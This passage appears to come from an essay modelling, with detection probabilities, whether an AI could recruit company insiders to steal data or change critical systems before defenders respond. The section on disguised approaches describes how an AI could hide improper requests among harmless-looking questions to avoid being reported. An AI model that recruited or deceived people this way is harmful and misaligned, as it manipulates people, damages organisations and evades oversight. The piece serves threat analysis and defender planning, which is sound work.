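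The AI may also achieve its aim before the defenders respond. If it needs only three acceptances, it has a 36% chance of getting them before the first recognised report. Usually, though, the recruits then have to do something. If the plan takes three days from the first offer to succeed, the chance that no recognised report has arrived by then is about 1 in 400 under these assumptions. But a report within those three days won't stop the plan if the defenders take a week to decide whether to act.

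Some damage is also permanent, like the theft of Coinbase's customer data. If the AI wants a single file, one recruit with an hour's head start may be enough, and losing the other 24 hardly matters. But recruits who are meant to supply information or protect the AI's access for months have to escape notice long after the warning has gone out. That gives defenders many more chances to catch them, including through the recruits' own mistakes.

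### When few people have the access

Many aims require help from specific employees, not just any 5,000. Suppose 40 people at a company can approve changes to a critical system, and each change needs approval from three of them. At an acceptance rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the 40 accepts is 18%, and the chance that at least three do is about 1 in 900. The AI could talk to all 40 at once, but so could a small human team, and the AI's capacity for thousands more conversations doesn't improve those odds.

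If each of the 40 has a 2% chance of reporting the offer and they all decide separately, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them reports it. They are likely to know each other, though, and if some of them compare their offers, a report becomes even more likely. The recipient is also more likely to take a report seriously when it comes from someone with that kind of access.

This limit applies only if the AI needs a particular organisation, for example because it wants to change how one laboratory or power station operates. An AI that wants to steal any saleable data can target many companies. If any of 125 similar companies would do, it has 5,000 people to approach and about a one-in-eight chance of finding three recruits in at least one company.

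### When people do not see what they are being asked

These figures are all for open offers. A reporting rate of 0.1% is plausible for disguised approaches. If the people who receive reports still recognise one in ten, the exposure rate is 1 in 10,000, below the threshold of 1 in 7,200. At that rate, 5,000 approaches produce an average of half a recognised report, with a 61% chance of none. A disguised campaign could therefore reach thousands of people with a better than even chance of going unrecognised.

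But the people who answer have not yet agreed to misuse anything. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 reply, and the AI eventually makes each of them an openly improper request. At the original rates, there is a 63% chance that at least one of these requests leads to a recognised report. The reports would also contain more evidence, and if that raised the recognition rate to 50%, the chance would rise above 99%.

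The disguise protects the recruiter completely only if the recruiter never has to make an improper request. An AI that can assemble what it wants from harmless-looking answers, each from someone who thinks they are advising a client, does not need anyone's knowing consent, so the detection-risk argument has little force. An employer can restore some of that force by explaining to staff what such a sequence of questions looks like.

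### When each side is right

The old argument holds best for an AI that would lose everything if exposed, and that needs several people in one organisation to keep doing something they know is wrong for months. If the organisation can also warn its staff within a day of the first recognised report, approaching thousands is close to the worst thing such an AI could do, and it would have to choose whom to approach as carefully as a human spy does.

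The claim that an AI escapes the argument is most plausible when its operators could accept losing the system. They would want something quick that any of a hundred organisations could supply, and the requests would look harmless until it was too late. They could expect insiders to report the requests, and even defenders to recognise some of them, and still succeed if each organisation kept its warning to itself.

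A campaign may fall between the two, and then the condition defenders can change most easily is how fast they respond. They can decide in advance who receives a report, who may warn the staff, and which other organisations to call the same day. They have less control over the other conditions, since they can't choose how much a recruiter minds exposure and can't always reduce the number of people with access.
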